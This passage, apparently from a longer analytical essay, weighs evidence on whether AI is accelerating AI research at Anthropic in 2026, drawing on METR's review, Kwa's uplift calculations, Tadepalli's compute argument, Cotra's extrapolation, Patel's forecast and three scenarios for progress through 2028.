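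The redactions would matter less if Anthropic's public statements were more informative. In August, according to Brinsa, the company said publicly that the speed-up from AI was significant but less than twofold. The private version of the document gave a central estimate just below two, and METR calculated from its figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97. Anthropic's public wording was accurate, but few readers would have guessed 1.97 from it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

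### A jump or a steeper trend

The scores of public models alone don't clearly show a change of pace. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI [recursive self-improvement] in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) concedes that they also fit a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview, with the same rate of progress before and after. He argues that the scores of Anthropic's internal models rule this out because they keep rising steeply after the jump.

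If there was a single step, model size and training compute could explain it. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Mythos Preview, suggests that the model may belong to a new, larger class and may have used more training compute than the trend would predict. Progress in later models could then slow again, though perhaps not to the old pace. METR's finding about training compute is evidence against this explanation, but it may mean only that compute did not grow faster over the period as a whole, in which case one model could still have been unusually large.

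The forum user dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in several ways in *dprkay's Shortform*. A jump at Mythos Preview fits quite well if the trend also becomes 1.63 times as steep from that point, or 1.69 times as steep starting ten weeks later. Allowing for a jump therefore reduces the acceleration but doesn't remove it. dprkay also warns that the error bars are very large and that the whole pattern might be noise.

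Even a real break in the trend does not necessarily come from AI doing research. Epoch AI found a break in 2024, when reasoning models arrived, and people had developed those models.

A total can also accelerate when none of its parts do. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, and Anthropic was becoming a larger part of the total. Suppose one company has revenue of 90 and grows 3.5-fold every year, while another has 10 and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third, although neither company has sped up. This kind of acceleration does not lead to an explosion, because the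 total can never grow more than tenfold a year.

### Compute for experiments

METR's finding concerns training compute, but researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that a company whose researchers become faster has a strong incentive to give them more compute for experiments. He uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt, in which

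speed of software progress ∝ labour<sup>0.55</sup> × research compute<sup>0.45</sup>.

Doubling both effective labour and research compute doubles the pace of progress, with labour contributing a factor of 1.46 and compute a factor of 1.37. Labour therefore accounts for only a little over half of the speedup, and some of the extra labour may have come from hiring rather than from AI. Tadepalli concludes that AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration is below 50%, not 80%.

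Extra compute costs money and needs chips, so an acceleration that depends on it can't continue on a fixed number of chips. This matters for a forecast even if Anthropic bought the extra compute because AI had made it more useful, and AI therefore deserves some of the credit for that part of the acceleration too.

### From lines of code to research speed

Figures for the output of AI researchers show much larger increases. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers each merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain.

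In a note from July 2026, Thomas Kwa of METR worked out what the eightfold rise might imply. He measures "researcher uplift", which is how many times faster a researcher would have to do everything, without AI, to achieve as much as with it. In his simplest model, a researcher's output is

Y = code<sup>β</sup> × other work<sup>1−β</sup>

where β is the share of time that went to coding before AI. If that was half, and AI helps with nothing else, eight times the code raises output by 8<sup>0.5</sup>, or about 2.8-fold.

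This assumes that code can partly replace other work such as planning experiments. Kwa varied that assumption and found, to a surprising degree, that it hardly matters:

| Elasticity of substitution between code and other work | Speed-up in coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (poor substitutes) | 23× | 17% | 2.75× |
| 1 | 8× | 50% | 2.83× |
| 2 (good substitutes) | 4.8× | 83% | 2.91× |

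If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers soon have little use for more of it. They would write eight times as much only if coding had become extremely fast, which would also free a lot of time for other work. If code is a good substitute, they spend most of their day on it, so a much smaller speed-up is enough to produce eight times as much. The two effects nearly cancel because 8 happens to be close to e<sup>2</sup>, about 7.4.

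Other assumptions matter more:

- **Time spent coding.** Kwa uses 50% throughout but is quite unsure of it. With 30%, the simple formula gives an uplift of only 1.9, and with 70% it gives 4.3.
- **High-stakes code.** If AI helps less with the code that matters most, the uplift falls to between 2.3 and 2.7.
- **Longer code.** In an earlier METR trial, developers wrote perhaps 1.8 times as much code for a task when they could use AI. Correcting for this turns the eightfold rise into a 4.4-fold one, and together with the previous adjustment it brings the uplift down to about 2. Kwa doubts that the problem is much worse than that. Anthropic's code per person rose from 2.5 to 5.8 times the old level in a single quarter, when AI was already writing most of it.
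- **Code that hardly matters.** People at METR now make tools they would never have written by hand, such as a diagram of how all the tasks in a project depend on one another.

Kwa's central estimate is an uplift of about 2.5, though he notes that some of his colleagues disagree.

Even a correct estimate of how much faster researchers work overstates how much faster research advances, because compute for experiments has not kept pace. By Greenblatt's formula, a researcher uplift of 2.83 with no extra compute speeds up research only 1.77-fold. If that speedup applies to algorithmic progress, which normally multiplies efficiency by six each year, while training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, overall progress becomes only about 1.4 times as fast. The eightfold rise in code is therefore compatible with a much smaller speedup in model progress.

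These numbers are for the spring of 2026 and are based on the assumption that AI helped only with code, so they don't contradict METR's estimate for October. But they show how much smaller the speedup in model progress can be than the speedup in researchers' own work.

People's own estimates have similar problems. In METR's (2026) survey of technical workers, published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, well above the 1.4- to 2-fold gain in the value of their work. Asked in the same way about different dates, respondents estimated that the gain in value had grown fairly slowly, from 1.3 times in March 2025 to 2 times in March 2026, and forecast 2.5 times for March 2027.

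Anthropic's staff give much higher figures. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that the company's fourfold figure from the spring is very unlikely to be literally true. It would mean that AI helps as much as having every employee do four hours of work in one, including meetings and thinking. By October, staff in informal Slack polls put the effect of the best internal model at 12 times on average, though METR treats the polls as very loose evidence.

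### Cotra's extrapolation

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, takes the polls more seriously. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, starts from the doubling of overall progress and works backwards:

1. Training compute is still growing at its old rate. For overall progress to double, algorithms have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. (With the growth rates used above, the figure is 2.9.) Cotra widens this to 2 to 3 because the size and cause of the acceleration are uncertain.
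2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If they matter equally and compute for experiments stays on trend, the gain in labour has to be the square of the gain in algorithms, or about 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months, keeping up the same pace takes even more labour, so the uplift may now be about 10 times.

This is close to the 12 times in the polls, which Cotra finds surprising given how rough both numbers are. But the calculation depends heavily on the second step. If labour and compute are poor substitutes, with an elasticity of 0.5, even unlimited labour can at most double research effort on a given stock of chips, so no uplift could produce a 2.5-fold gain in algorithms. Either the elasticity is higher than 0.5, or extra compute for experiments produced part of the gain, as Tadepalli argues, or the acceleration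 is smaller than METR's central estimate.

Cotra's next step is to let the acceleration compound. She writes that a naive extrapolation would then lead to superintelligence within a year.

A simple calculation shows how that could happen. Anthropic's models now improve as much in one year as they used to in two. Suppose the speed doubles again after every further two years' worth of progress at the old rate. Each block of progress then takes half as long as the last, as in Solomonoff's argument, and all of them fit into 24 months. If the speed doubles after every one year's worth instead, they fit into 12 months. One year of data isn't enough to determine how much progress it takes to double the speed, or whether the next doubling will take more. If Naam is right that in September the loop was still 5 to 10 times too weak to sustain itself, AI's help alone could not keep shortening the blocks.

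Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for this kind of acceleration. Progress has to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and the increase has to be plausibly attributable to AI. The company told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. METR's central estimates are that AI alone sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7, which would fall short. But the threshold could still have been met, because METR's error bars are wide and "plausibly attributable" is a loose standard.

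### Patel's forecast and its critics

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. In November 2026 he answered readers who had objected to his essay on recursive self-improvement. One reader, who used AI every day at work and saw nothing of the kind, asked whether Patel had a real job in which he did the same. Patel agrees that AI is still worse than people at almost everything. He says GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't be his video editor.

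Patel argues that AI can speed up its own development by being good at AI research, even if it isn't good at most other jobs. In AI research, as in mathematics, a program can check many of the results. He imagines that a system such as GPT-7 or GPT-8 would then make as much progress in one year as separated GPT-3 from GPT-6, and that its successors would be as general as people are. GPT-3 came out in 2020, so that is about six years of progress. METR estimates that the pace of progress at Anthropic had doubled by October, so Patel's forecast requires the acceleration to continue well beyond that.

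Cindy Wu objected that somebody has to define a measure before an AI can improve on it. In her view, turning vague aims into targets that a system can't game is most of the work of building general AI. Patel replied that researchers could measure how well a model predicts text it has never seen, how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game, or how quickly a model trained only on texts from before 1700 works out general relativity. He also argued that good methods spread beyond their original purpose. The transformer began as a way to translate languages, and developers first tested reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programs.

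The point about methods is strong. The proposed targets are less convincing, because a target can be easy to check and still miss what matters. For example, text prediction barely distinguished GPT-4o from the much more capable o3. Wu's objection also fits the results of Kinniment and colleagues, whose models could complete long, well-specified tasks but could not design a useful evaluation. Designing evaluations is close to what Wu says is the hard part.

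### Three predictions for the next two years

A doubling of speed could be the start of several different curves. dprkay reads METR's graph as showing a rise of about 29 index points a year, which implies about 15 before October 2025. In the table below we round these to 30 and 15. The predictions differ in what happens to AI's contribution from now on:

- **A one-time doubling of speed.** AI has made research faster but adds nothing further. Ideas keep getting harder to find, so progress drifts back towards the old pace. We assume that half of the extra speed disappears each year.
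- **A steady faster exponential.** AI's contribution keeps growing, but only enough to offset the growing difficulty. Progress stays at twice the old pace.
- **A rising growth rate.** AI's contribution grows faster than the difficulty. We assume that the speed doubles every year, from twice the old pace now to eight times in two years.

| Prediction | Points gained in year 1 | Points gained in year 2 | Increase in training compute that would bring the same two-year gain |
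|---|---|---|---|
| Old pace, for comparison | 15 | 15 | 100-fold |
| One-time doubling of speed | 26 | 20 | 1,200-fold |
| Steady faster exponential | 30 | 30 | 10,000-fold |
| Rising growth rate | 43 | 87 | 500 million-fold |

The last column uses Cunningham and colleagues' figure of 4.5 points for each doubling of compute. The calculation is rough, and nobody knows whether the index would still mean anything after a gain of 130 points. Only the bottom row resembles the speeding-up phase in Ord's account of an explosion, and only that scenario makes a fast takeoff likely. The steady exponential is very fast compared with any other technology, but it would bring the same gain every two years.

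The first year's results probably won't show which of the three predictions is right. METR's 95% interval runs from about 23 to 42 points a year, which covers two of them and nearly reaches the third. The predictions should be easy to tell apart in the second year, if the benchmarks can still measure progress by then. METR notes that Anthropic's models are already close to the maximum score on many of them.

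The time horizon is a second check. It was doubling about every 3.6 months in November 2026. If it keeps pace with the index, its doubling time in late 2028 should still be 3.6 months under the steady exponential, almost six months if the boost fades, and about four weeks if the growth rate keeps rising.

Release dates are a poor basis for either check, because companies use their best models internally long before releasing them, and never release some of them. METR instead used the date when most Anthropic employees got access to a model. If other companies published those dates, outsiders could see whether the intervals between equally large gains were getting shorter.

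Slower progress could mean that the boost was fading or that companies had chosen to slow down, as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to do in September. The rise in scores would slow in either case, so researchers would need to know how much labour and compute companies were still putting into improving their models. The same data would help to test Tadepalli's explanation. If research compute stopped growing faster than before but progress stayed fast, AI labour would account for most of the speed-up.

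The most informative test may come from automating AI research. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and plausibly does nearly all of it by the end of that year. If that happened and the models still improved at only twice the old pace, experiments or some other bottleneck would be holding research back. If progress instead became several times faster within months, without a matching rise in compute, it would be hard to argue that the feedback loop is weak.
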